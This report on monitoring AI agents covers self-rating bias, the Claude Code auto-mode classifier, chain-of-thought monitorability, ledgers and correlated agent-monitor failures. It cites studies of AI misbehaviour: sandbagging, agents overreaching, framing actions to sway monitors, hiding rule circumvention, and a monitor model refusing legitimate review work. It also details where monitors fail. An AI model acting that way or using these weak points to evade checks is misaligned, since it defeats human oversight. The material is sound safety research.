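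Telling a model who wrote a patch had little effect on its ratings. When a user pasted an insecure patch into a new conversation and attributed it to the model itself, to another model or to nobody, each model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on the ten-point scale. Placing the patch where the model's own reply would be caused the large shifts.

Letting Claude Sonnet 4 do more hidden reasoning before it rated the risk of code did not consistently reduce the bias either. The researchers tested this on only one model and one task, so the result is weak evidence about reasoning in general.

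### Why tests on fixed examples overrate a self-monitor

In the coding tests, the bias was strongest when a model rated a patch it had written, and it often disappeared when the same model rated another model's patch in the same position. A monitor can therefore score better on stored examples than it performs in use. Claude Sonnet 4 reached an AUROC of 0.99 on GPT-5's patches in both the same-turn and previous-turn formats, whereas GPT-5 reached only 0.89 and 0.92 on its own patches. These results come from different judges, so they don't isolate the effect of authorship. When the researchers paired each model as judge with each model as author, the bias was again concentrated on models' own work.

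Suppose a developer tests a monitor on stored patches from other authors, finds that nearly all failing patches score below 5, and sets the monitor to block everything below 5. In use, the monitor runs inside the agent's conversation and rates the agent's own patches. If this setup raises a failing patch's score by two points, a patch that would have scored 4 scores 6 and goes through. The monitor then misses more failing patches than it did in the test.

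The on-policy pattern is also evidence that prompt wording alone doesn't explain the leniency. If a follow-up question merely sounded friendlier than a request in a new conversation, the model should have become more lenient towards all patches, not just its own.

Repetition does not seem to explain the bias in judgments of code correctness. A model that writes a patch and is later shown it again might find it more acceptable because it appears twice in the context, but in the published prompts the patch appears only once, and the user then asks about "the above patch". The bias also appeared when the model's reasoning was no longer in the conversation, so the bias does not depend on the model seeing the steps that led to the patch.

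Differences between models could also be mistaken for leniency, because a good programmer may rate its own patches above a rival's and simply be right. To see how a test can remove this problem, suppose that judge J gives author A's patch the rating

r(J, A) = s_J + q_A + b·[J = A]

Here s_J is how generously the judge rates in general, q_A is the quality of the author's patches, and b is the judge's extra leniency towards its own patches, which applies only when J and A are the same model. For two models, subtracting the average rating they give each other from the average rating they give themselves cancels the generosity and quality terms and leaves only b. The study's main comparison avoids the problem more directly by having one model rate the same patch in two positions. Without the positional cue, GPT-5's ratings of its own code were close to those of Claude Sonnet 4, which suggests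 that quality and general strictness do not explain the result.

The evidence is less consistent outside coding. Models also shifted their ratings in the prepared computer-use scenarios, although they had not chosen any of the actions. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier version of the study, reports that models rated a click on a phishing link as 20 per cent less risky after the experimenters had forced them to make it. In off-policy judgments of essays, the direction of the shift varied across the ten models. Seven became stricter, including Gemma 3 by 2.42 points, while Claude 3.5 Haiku became more lenient by 0.74. A test on fixed examples can therefore hide the bias, show some of it or suggest the opposite, depending on the task.

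### Does a fresh session find more errors?

Khullar and colleagues measured how models rate a given action. A reviewer also has to find faults that nobody has pointed out. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested whether a model finds more of them in a fresh session. The test used 30 artifacts (ten pieces of code, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the artifacts and the errors, then reviewed each artifact three times under each of four conditions.

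Song scored the reviews by their F1, which combines precision P, the share of reported faults that match a planted error, with recall R, the share of planted errors that the reviewer finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The table gives F1 in per cent. The last column gives the p-value for the difference from a fresh session that sees only the artifact. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the conditions did not differ. Song adjusted the p-values for the number of comparisons.

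| Review | What the reviewer sees | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | Artifact only | 37.2 | 25.0 | 23.7 | 28.6 | – |
| One review in the same session | Whole conversation | 25.7 | 28.6 | Excluded | 27.1 | 0.26 |
| Fresh session with the request | Original request and artifact | 23.8 | 20.8 | 26.9 | 23.8 | 0.057 |
| Second review in the same session | Whole conversation and first review | 18.7 | 22.5 | 23.9 | 21.7 | 0.004 |

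The first version of the paper claimed that the fresh session beat all three alternatives, based on a statistical test of the first run, the only run in which the fresh session performed best. The corrected version averages over the runs, and only the fresh session's advantage over a second review in the original session remains significant. A team that wants a second review should probably get it from a fresh session, but these data don't show that a fresh review beats a single review in the original session.

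The recall figures are even less favourable for a monitor. One review in the same session found 28.3 per cent of the planted errors, while the fresh session found 27.1 per cent. The fresh session had a slightly higher F1 because it was more precise, with fewer reports that matched no planted error. Both reviewers missed more than 70 per cent of the errors, so the choice of session mattered much less than the difficulty of the task.

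The comparison also changes more than the session, because only the reviewer in the same session saw the original request. When both see the request, the fresh session has the lower average, 23.8 against 27.1 per cent, but Song did not test that difference for significance. The reviewers' language also differed. Those in the same session wrote in Korean, the language of the artifacts, while those in fresh sessions wrote in English. English may have helped the model to reason, but the scoring program compared keywords with Korean descriptions and may have given English reviews too little credit.

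The records behind the study are weak. The session that ran the experiment transcribed the reviews into files and did not keep the model's raw output. In one run from that session, 92 per cent of the fault descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Song could not confirm that a model had produced them and excluded the run. The exclusion changes the outcome, because all three comparisons would be significant with the run included. The remaining runs are also unverified, and Song adds in a later paper that in several of them all 30 files have the same timestamp. Song is the sole author of both papers, and *Cross-Context Review* has not been peer reviewed.

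Planted errors may also be a poor test of self-attribution bias, because the model did not make them while trying to do the task well. The experiment therefore resembles an off-policy test, in which Khullar and colleagues often found little bias, so Song's small difference is compatible with the larger one they found.

A model is not a reliable judge of its own mistakes, even in a fresh session. In *Articulate but Wrong*, Reddy, Lolla and Sanku (2026) had eleven models convert short programs from Python 2 to Python 3. Each model then judged in a separate call whether its conversion behaved like the original, but was not told that the conversion was its own. Some programs were chosen because conversion can silently change their results. The models made 262 conversions of these programs that did so, and approved 83 of them (31.7 per cent).

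Many of these mistakes concerned division. Dividing 5 by 2 gives 2 in Python 2 but 2.5 in Python 3. One model correctly explained this difference but still concluded that the program's behaviour had not changed. It approved all of its own faulty conversions in this set, while six other models approved none of theirs. The study shows that a model can misjudge its own work without any cue that the work is its own. It has no condition with shared context, so it doesn't measure how much a fresh session helps. Most of the eleven models tested are old by now, but they include GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

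### The self-correction blind spot

An agent may also have to notice a mistake without being asked for a review. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. In the simplest case, the text gives 3 as the answer to 1 + 1. A typical model corrects the error when it is in the user's message, but often ends the reply without correcting it when the error is in its own.

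Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot and measures it as

B = 1 − P(correct | own reply) / P(correct | user's message)

where each probability is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right final answer despite the error. If B is 0, the position of the error makes no difference. If B is 1, the model never recovers from an error in its own reply, although it can recover from the same error elsewhere. For example, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, reached the right answer to school mathematics problems in 65.2 per cent of cases when the error was in the user's message and in 1.9 per cent when it was in its own reply. Its blind spot is therefore 1 − 0.019/0.652, or about 97 per cent.

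The blind spot averaged 64.5 per cent across 14 open models that do not produce extended reasoning. The tests ranged from trivial questions to mathematical solutions containing real errors by language models. Two closed models had smaller but still considerable blind spots, at 52.5 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. The blind spot was small or negative in models trained to reason at length.

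Tsui inserted the errors, so most of the experiment is off-policy, and these percentages do not measure how many errors a model misses in use. Tsui chose this design because a model that fails to correct its own mistake may not know the right answer. A model that corrects an inserted error in one position but overlooks it in the other must have known enough to correct it.

Tsui also took errors that three small models had themselves made and left uncorrected, and presented them in the user's message. The models then corrected between 4.3 and 10.8 per cent of them, depending on the model and the source of the errors. The models were able to catch these errors but had not done so in their own replies. They still missed the other 90 per cent or so, perhaps because they lacked the knowledge to correct them. Using a fresh session of the same model as the monitor may therefore remove the leniency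 but still miss most of the mistakes.

Tsui found a large off-policy effect, while Khullar and colleagues found a weak one in code. A difference between the tasks may explain this. Tsui's models were continuing a reply, and nobody asked them to check anything. In the previous-turn condition of the coding tests, a user explicitly asked for a rating, which may itself have prompted the model to look again. Tsui found that adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent on average. The blind spot is therefore better evidence about agents that must interrupt themselves than about monitors that must answer a question.

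### Tests on models of 2026

The models in these experiments are mostly one or more generations old. The main exception is Claude Opus 4.6 in Song's study, and the results there are inconclusive. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It is only a partial replication because it tests explicit labels but not shared conversations.

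Ten models each chose sets of 20 story elements from a pool of 200 ready-made sentences. The same models then rated the sets on a scale from 1 to 7, first without labels. The researchers paired each judge's own set with another model's set that the judge had rated about equally. The judges then rated the sets again, with each set labeled as "your own selection" or as the work of another language model, sometimes falsely.

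On average, judges rated a set 0.43 points higher when it was labeled as their own than when it was labeled as another model's, and who had actually chosen the set made no measurable difference. All ten judges showed a gap in this direction, but it arose in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its ratings for sets labeled as its own and did not reliably change them for sets labeled as another model's. GPT-5.5 instead lowered its ratings for sets labeled as another model's and left them unchanged for sets labeled as its own.

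This effect is similar in size to the weak effect of labels that Khullar and colleagues reported, although the two results appear to conflict. A gap of 0.43 on a scale six points wide is about 7 per cent of the range, while half a point on a ten-point scale is 5 per cent. Labels probably have an effect, but it looks small compared with the shifts from placing an action in the model's own turn. The effect also depends on the kind of judgment. When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, the label "your own" raised the overall rating by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but slightly lowered the rating for feasibility. Neither task had a correct answer, so the experiment cannot show whether labels make a monitor miss more violations.

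*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) gives a reason not to expect the same result from all newer models. When Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 reviewed their own draft programs, GPT-5.5's drafts had room for improvement, but the review had little to add to Claude's. The paper's explanation is that Claude at high reasoning effort may already catch most errors while it writes, whereas GPT-5.5 leaves more for a later check. A self-review that finds nothing may therefore reflect careful work rather than leniency, and an experimenter has to know which faults remain in the program to tell the two apart.

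None of these newer tests repeats Khullar and colleagues' main comparison, in which a model rates an action it really took, both in the context where it acted and in a fresh context. The size of that effect in the newer models is therefore still unknown.

### What could cause the leniency?

Khullar and colleagues suggest that earlier output acts as a commitment, much as people defend choices they have already made. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) supports this idea. Language models that could see their earlier answer became more confident in it without any new information, and were less willing to change it after contrary advice. Khullar and colleagues also ran multiple-choice tests in which models rated all the options, picked one and rated them again. The models rated the chosen option higher the second time, although they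 had not written it. This effect was weaker and less consistent than the one in code.

Commitment cannot fully explain the leniency, because models also rated the phishing click as less risky when the experimenters had forced them to make it. In those cases the model had not chosen to click, and only the record presented the click as its own.

Familiarity with the text could also explain the leniency, because a model's own phrasing is more predictable to it than other text, and it may rate predictable text more highly. But the patch is just as familiar to a fresh session of the same model, so familiarity alone cannot explain why the rating changes with position. Chae and colleagues found no general preference for a model's own selections when they removed the labels and corrected for quality and for how strict each judge was. They left two judges out of that analysis because at least 81 per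 cent of those judges' ratings fell on two adjacent scores, but a further analysis of all ten judges also showed no significant preference. However, the models did not write anything in the task, so the result does not rule out an effect of style.

Familiarity might still matter in combination with position. A model could treat text in its own turn as its own work only if the text also looks like something it would have written. This would explain why inserting another model's patch often removes the bias, and why moving the model's own patch, unchanged, to a fresh session also removes it.

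The best direct evidence for the conversational role comes from inside the models. Tsui compared the activations, the numbers that a model computes while it processes a text, for the same error in the two positions. Averaging over N errors gives a direction in the space of activations:

d = (1/N) Σ (h_own − h_user)

Here h_own and h_user are the activations at the end of the error when it appears in the model's reply and in the user's message. Tsui then subtracted a multiple of d while the model was processing an error in its own reply, which made its internal state more like the one for a user's error. This raised the share of mathematics problems that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly from 1.9 per cent to as much as 31.4 per cent. A random vector of the same length raised it to at most 2.8 per cent. The role therefore has a causal effect on correction, at least in the two small models that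 Tsui examined this way. However, changing the role also changes the turn in which the error appears, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of role and turn.

The word "Wait" helped a great deal even though it barely moved the activations along this direction, so Tsui concludes that at least two mechanisms are involved. Training data probably contributes to both. Ordinary training examples contain almost no passages where a writer notices and corrects a mistake, while examples from reasoning models contain many. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from reasoning models reduced its blind spot by 76 per cent. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) interprets the same findings differently, treating the role as primary and "Wait" as incidental. On this view, a model can still revise the content of its own reasoning but cannot easily single out that reasoning as an object and flag an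 error in it.

Context length explains little in these experiments. Tsui used the same text in both positions, and Khullar and colleagues used short exchanges. Context length could have contributed in Song's study, because a working session can exceed 50,000 tokens while a fresh review needs about 5,000.

Commitment, recognition and role are hard to separate because all three are present when an agent reviews what it has just done. But a developer can avoid much of the bias without knowing how much each contributes. Khullar and colleagues recommend moving the transcript and the action into a new context, where the model reads them as material from a user. The monitor can then read the whole conversation without judging from within it. Their experiments did not cover long, many-turn transcripts, so they don't show how well this works when the model wrote most of the material itself.

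## How much of the task's context should a separate monitor receive?

A monitor that runs in its own context reads only what its designer passes to it. The designer may pass everything from the user's first instruction to the agent's private reasoning, or just the command the agent wants to run. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is a well-documented example. It runs commands and edits files on the user's computer, and by default it used to ask for approval each time. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93 per cent of these requests, and people who approve so often stop paying close attention.

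In auto mode, a language model that Anthropic calls a classifier decides in the user's place whether to allow an agent's actions. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project folder without approval, but it needs the classifier's approval for most shell commands, web requests, changes outside the folder and launches of subagents.

The classifier works in two stages. It first gives a yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block the action when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, it rereads the same text, reasons step by step, and may then allow the action. Most actions pass the first stage, so the classifier reasons step by step only about the few that don't. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic described this design.

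The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the tools' outputs, the agent's prose and the agent's descriptions of its tool calls.

### The inputs one by one

The user's instructions show what the user has authorised. When Anthropic tried a classifier that read only tool calls, it missed fewer dangerous actions than any other version but also blocked things that users had plainly asked for. However, instructions can mislead a monitor when they resemble permission. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed changes to a program) has not asked the agent to overwrite the project's history. In the incident-response system, an engineer's message to get the database working again asks for help but does not approve a restart.

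The only input that a monitor at a decision point always needs is the proposed action. However, a command that runs a script reveals little if the monitor can't read the script. Anthropic therefore tells the classifier to judge the contents of any file that the agent wrote and then tries to run, and to treat a chain of commands as one action.

Even the full text of a command may not show whether it is harmful. For example, a common command that discards all uncommitted changes to a program does no damage if there are none. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by August 2026 the classifier also received the current state of the project before such commands. Before an upload, it checked whether the destination was public, private or trusted. Facts like these give the monitor more context without exposing it to the agent's opinion of its own work.

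Tool results show what earlier steps found and where a value came from. Suppose a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123. Without the tool results, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up. Anthropic still withholds tool results from the classifier because they may contain prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a web page or file to take control of the agent. These could also influence a monitor that reads them. A separate program scans the results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if something looks suspicious.

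In the incident-response system, the agent receives approvals as tool results when it looks them up, so a monitor that doesn't receive tool results would have to get approvals directly from the approval service.

The agent's explanation can point the monitor to a fact it might overlook, such as an approval far back in the record. But the agent can also present a guess as a fact, for example by claiming that the user implicitly approved an action. Anthropic removes these explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. When Anthropic tested a version that included both the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier did worse on a set of actions that had gone beyond the user's wishes. The company suggests that a shorter record is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing. The test added both inputs at once, so it doesn't show which one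 caused the drop, and Anthropic doesn't report the drop's size.

Messages from other agents show how a job passed from one agent to the next, but they can make a task look authorised when it isn't. Inside a subagent's conversation, the orchestrator's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so a monitor that reads only this conversation will mistake the orchestrator's instruction for the user's. Anthropic therefore also runs the classifier when one agent delegates work to another, while the user's words are still in the record. It runs again when the subagent returns its results, in case something the subagent read has hijacked it. The classifier can refuse the task at delegation, but on return it only adds a warning for the agent that receives the results. In a system with shared notes, a monitor would also need each entry's author, so that it doesn't mistake the diagnosing agent's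 "restart approved" for an entry from the approval service.

### How often auto mode is wrong

Anthropic measured false alarms on tool calls by its employees. It measured misses on 52 real actions in which the agent overreached while trying to help, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders.

| | False alarms, 10,000 real tool calls | Misses, 52 real overreaching actions | Misses, 1,000 artificial data leaks |
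|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage examines only what the first has blocked, so it can remove false alarms but can't catch anything the first stage missed. It cuts false alarms by about 95 per cent and more than doubles misses. After a false alarm, the agent learns why the classifier blocked the action and can try another way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the system hands the decision to the user.

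A miss rate of 17 per cent means about nine of the 52 actions. With so few cases, a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 9 to 30 per cent. That interval assumes a random sample, but Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused an action or somebody had flagged it later, so the set excludes overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something in the conversation as consent, such as an earlier approval for a similar action. Showing the classifier more of the conversation might give it more text that looks like consent. Where the system keeps a record of the exact actions approved, providing that record would probably help more.

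Anthropic published further figures in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. It had hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding tasks in a test environment. Midway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They rejected 143 of the commands (13.6 per cent), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89 per cent). The testers rejected about 17 per cent of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate did not change.

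The testers added little to the classifier. They rejected only six commands that the classifier would have allowed, while the classifier blocked 800 that a tester had approved. Requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier alone.

The study is better evidence that people approve requests without reading them than that the classifier has the right inputs. The testers weren't risking their own projects, so they may have been less careful than real users. The comparison also doesn't include how often either side rejected harmless commands.

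Anthropic also compared real sessions, but only ones that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Anthropic made all these measurements itself, and outside researchers have since reported failures. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

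### What the agent's written reasoning adds

Auto mode's classifier does not read the agent's chain of thought, but for some rules the evidence is in that reasoning. Suppose the repairing agent restarts the database for incident 18 after reasoning that there is no approval but that nobody will check. Another agent makes the same restart because it believes the shared notes. Both restarts break the approval rule, so a monitor for that rule doesn't need to see either agent's reasoning, but a monitor for deliberate violations can tell the two agents apart only by their reasoning.

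OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the example of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. It is hard to tell from the answers alone whether the model couldn't do better or chose not to. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint statement by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, recommends monitoring the chain of thought for intent to misbehave, but warns that the method misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

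Experiments support this case. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) compared monitors with and without access to the agent's reasoning. Access helped when the agent mentioned a hidden task in its reasoning but showed no sign of it in its tool calls. The researchers still gave monitors only the agent's actions in their main tests, because the reasoning may be unavailable or may not reflect what drives the agent. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a weak monitor of a strong agent improves when it has more time to compute, and improves faster if it can read the agent's reasoning. Asking the agent follow-up questions and showing the monitor the agent's reasoning about them also helped.

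How much a monitor can learn without seeing the agent's reasoning also depends on what the agent includes in its answer. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested looped models, which process each word by running the same layers several times. Monitors that saw only the final answer did much worse than those that saw the reasoning. In several examples, more loops led to a shorter answer that left out how a hint in the question had influenced the model, although the reasoning still mentioned that influence.

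GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows that an agent's reasoning can become less useful to a monitor from one model to the next. OpenAI had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answer questions about what Astra had done. The monitor read either the task and Astra's reasoning, the task and Astra's actions, or all of it. Apart from a correction for noise, the score is

(1 − miss rate) × (1 − false-alarm rate)

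A monitor that flags everything has no misses but scores 0, because its false-alarm rate is 1.

In tests that did not push the agent to evade monitoring, a monitor that read only the reasoning scored lower on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most reasoning lengths, and a monitor that read everything scored lower at most output lengths. A monitor that read only the actions scored higher on Astra. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter reasoning, which often omits the evidence a monitor needs and is sometimes empty. Much of the gap closes at greater lengths. In some coding tasks, Astra also described a way around the rules as ordinary code restructuring.

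The better scores from actions alone are partly good news, because in some tests Astra was more open about what had influenced its answers. But in another test, the monitor caught Astra more often because Astra hid confidential figures less skilfully than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

The system card also describes cases in which reasoning misled the monitor. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes tried a forbidden shortcut and then reversed it, and the monitor raised a false alarm because the reasoning looked suspicious. In two other cases, the monitor missed a violation because long reasoning had confused it about, for example, whether approval came before the agent ran the code. Missing context also caused errors, because a monitor that read only the task and the reasoning could not see an approval the user gave in a later message.

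Reasoning is also weaker evidence if an agent can control how it is written. OpenAI instructed its models to write their reasoning in particular ways, such as all in lower case or without certain words. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9 per cent of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 per cent. Astra can also do harder tasks without written reasoning, in which case even a monitor with full access can check only the actions.

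OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company has seen no evidence of Astra hiding the reasoning for a task inside unrelated text, and reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent can therefore behave better overall and still be harder to catch when it misbehaves.

Developers can check whether an agent's reasoning is still worth reading by testing the same monitor with and without it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) argues that developers should publish the difference in performance and, if it shrinks, reconsider their efforts to preserve readable reasoning. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read the reasoning still did substantially better than those that saw only actions.

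A company can use different inputs for different purposes. OpenAI's production monitor for Astra reads the full record, including the reasoning. Anthropic treats the action-only classifier and chain-of-thought monitoring as complementary, because the classifier can stop a harmful action whatever the agent wrote, while chain-of-thought monitoring can catch bad intent behind actions that look harmless.

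### When the record gets long

Adding inputs makes the record longer, and a monitor may handle a long record badly even if the record contains everything relevant. *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an agent that settles a user's debts to her friends. The monitor read the tool calls and their results, but not the agent's reasoning, and rated the record for suspicion from 1 to 5. The researchers lengthened the records with harmless emails and file searches, in some cases to more than 50,000 tokens.

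They made pairs of records that differed only in a violation, of four kinds:

- The agent pays an address that differs from the correct one by a single letter.
- The agent pays a different person from the one who holds the role the user named.
- The agent splits a forbidden transfer into several smaller ones.
- The agent takes money from a fund that the user had ruled out.

Their measure, the suspicion gap, is the difference between the average ratings:

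Δ = μ(malicious) − μ(benign)

A good monitor has a large positive gap between its suspicion ratings for malicious and benign records. The abstract of *Paranoid Monitors* reports that, beyond 30,000 tokens, standard monitors rated the benign records as more suspicious than the malicious ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap was close to zero above 50,000 tokens. Its performance fell most with length on misspelt addresses and split transfers. It was poor at detecting the other two kinds of violation at every length, so length was not its only problem.

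Long records can also cause the opposite error. *Classifier Context Rot* found that frontier models acting as monitors miss dangerous actions more often in very long transcripts of otherwise harmless work. Reminders within the transcript and more frequent checks partly helped. The two studies used different tasks and prompts, but both suggest that a monitor's results on short records may not hold for a long session.

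*The Oversight Gap* (2026) separates this problem from missing information. When a record lacked the fact that decided the case, monitors were right about half the time, whether the session had 2 turns or 64, as expected when an observation isn't property-sufficient. When the record included that fact, length affected some monitors much more than others. Two of the seven were almost perfect on short sessions and barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-session results predicted the drop.

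### Ledgers

Yang and colleagues propose splitting the monitor's work between two models. One reads the full record and writes a ledger, a short list of relevant facts such as who received which payment. The other reads only the ledger and judges whether the agent broke a rule. For most kinds of violation, this method raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's suspicion gap above 1.5 in records of more than 50,000 tokens.

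The ledger also reduced refusals. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to judge records with split transfers in 80 to 100 per cent of cases, apparently because it misread the question as a request to help with money laundering. It did not refuse the neutral request to list the payments. With the neutral wording, however, the second model sometimes failed to recognise a plain list of small payments as an attempt to get around a limit. The ledger did little to help Claude 3.5 Haiku, the weakest of the seven models tested, on the harder tasks.

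This comparison probably overstates the benefit of the ledger itself, because some of the gain may come from better instructions. The first model had a separate prompt for each kind of violation, so it could collect the relevant facts, and the second judged those facts by specific rules. The standard monitor was given only a general instruction to look for suspicious behaviour and not to treat actions as suspicious merely because they lacked explicit authorisation.

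*Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter test, in which a model wrote a ledger of what an agent had done without knowing the rules the ledger would be checked against. Gemma 4 12B, a small open model, wrote ledgers from 900 records of agents doing office work, serving customers and solving telephone problems. The same model then checked either the ledger or the full record against a rule. Checking the ledger gave significantly better results than checking the full record on four of eight sets of rules, and the other four showed no significant difference.

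Much of the benefit came from rules that combine several facts. For one rule, which forbade emails to anyone whose address the user had not mentioned, the AUROC was 0.84 with the ledger and 0.59 with the full record. A larger model, Gemma 4 31B, reached only 0.63 with the full record, but it did better with the full record on some other rules, including those that required counting orders or adding up amounts.

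A simpler change to the prompt may give much of the same improvement. When the small model read the full record but listed the relevant actions before judging them, the ledger's advantage on the combined rules almost disappeared (0.780 against 0.772). With this prompt, the full record was slightly better for rules that forbid a single action in the office tasks. A ledger may therefore help mainly by making the monitor establish the facts before judging, which it can also do when it reads the full record.

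The ledger still has the advantage in cost when there are many rules to check. If writing a ledger costs W tokens, a check of the full record costs F and a check of the ledger costs L, the ledger is cheaper once the number of checks k satisfies

k > W / (F − L)

In the office tasks, W was about 32,000, F about 30,000 and L about 2,100. The right side is then about 1.1, so the ledger saves tokens from the second rule onwards. Checking eight rules with it took about a fifth of the tokens needed without it. At a decision point, however, the agent would have to wait while the system updated the ledger. Nagarajan and colleagues designed their ledger for checking stored records afterwards.

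Whoever writes a ledger decides what the monitor will not see. Nagarajan and colleagues found that their ledgers lost evidence from long tool outputs and message contents, and failed when they did not record who had taken an action. A ledger for the incident-response system might read "restart approved for incident 18, database restarted". Every word could come from the record, but the ledger would omit that the approval came from the diagnosing agent's note, so the monitor would find no violation.

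## Does using a different model make the monitor independent?

A designer can run the monitor on a different model from the agent's, preferably one from another company. How much this helps depends on whether the monitor is reliable on the tasks where the agent goes wrong. It helps little if both models do poorly on the same tasks.

### When the agent and the monitor fail together

Suppose that the agent breaks a rule on task x with probability a(x), and that the monitor misses this violation with probability m(x). The probability of an undetected violation on that task is a(x)·m(x). Writing E for the average over all tasks, the probability for the whole system is

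E[a·m] = E[a]·E[m] + Cov(a, m)

The covariance, Cov(a, m), is positive if the monitor tends to miss violations more often on tasks where the agent breaks the rule more often, and negative if it tends to miss them less often on those tasks. Multiplying the two averages gives the right answer only when the covariance is zero.

Suppose that 80 per cent of tasks in the incident-response system are easy, because nothing in the shared notes contradicts the approval log. The other 20 per cent are hard, because the notes contain something that looks like an approval. The table compares two possible monitors for the same agent.

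| | Easy tasks (80%) | Hard tasks (20%) | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent breaks the rule | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| Monitor A misses a violation | 10% | 60% | 20% |
| Monitor B misses a violation | 22.5% | 10% | 20% |
| Undetected violations with A | 0.5% | 18% | 4% |
| Undetected violations with B | 1.1% | 3% | 1.5% |

Both monitors have an average miss rate of 20 per cent, so if their misses were independent of the agent's violations, undetected violations would occur in 0.10 × 0.20 = 2 per cent of tasks. Monitor A lets through twice as many because it is weak on the same tasks as the agent. Monitor B is strong on the hard tasks, so it lets through fewer than 2 per cent.

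A developer who planted one violation in every task would measure a miss rate of 20 per cent for both monitors. But in use, 60 per cent of the violations come from the hard tasks, so monitor A misses 40 per cent of all violations and monitor B misses 15 per cent. A monitor's average score on a test set is therefore weak evidence of how well it works with a particular agent.

The mathematics comes from research on redundant software. In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the answer that most of the programs give. Engineers have also used pairs of programs as alarms, as in a Swedish railway system from the 1980s that turned signals red if two separately written programs disagreed. If both programs made the same mistake, they agreed, so the signals did not change. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version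 programming?* (2026), researchers first proposed N-version programming in 1978, and cheap code from language models has led people to experiment with it again.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out what happens when some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that a randomly chosen programmer's program fails on input x with probability θ(x). Two programmers who never communicate then produce programs that fail together with probability

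E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The variance of θ can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Two programs can therefore fail together more often than independence predicts, even if their authors worked separately. If easy and hard inputs occur in the same proportions as above, and each program fails on 5 per cent of the easy ones and 30 per cent of the hard ones, both fail on 2 per cent of inputs instead of the 1 per cent that independence would give.

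Littlewood and Miller later extended the model to programs that teams develop by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, so the covariance between the two functions replaces the variance, and it can be negative. An agent and its monitor fit this extended version. Using a different model for the monitor changes its difficulty function, m(x), but misleading notes can keep m(x) high on the hard tasks.

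Testing can also affect how much the failures overlap. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each program more reliable but may make the programs less diverse. Something similar could happen if two AI companies improve their models on the same public benchmarks.

### What separate programmers got wrong

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a large test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before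 the researchers ran it on a million random inputs and compared its results with those of a reference program.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

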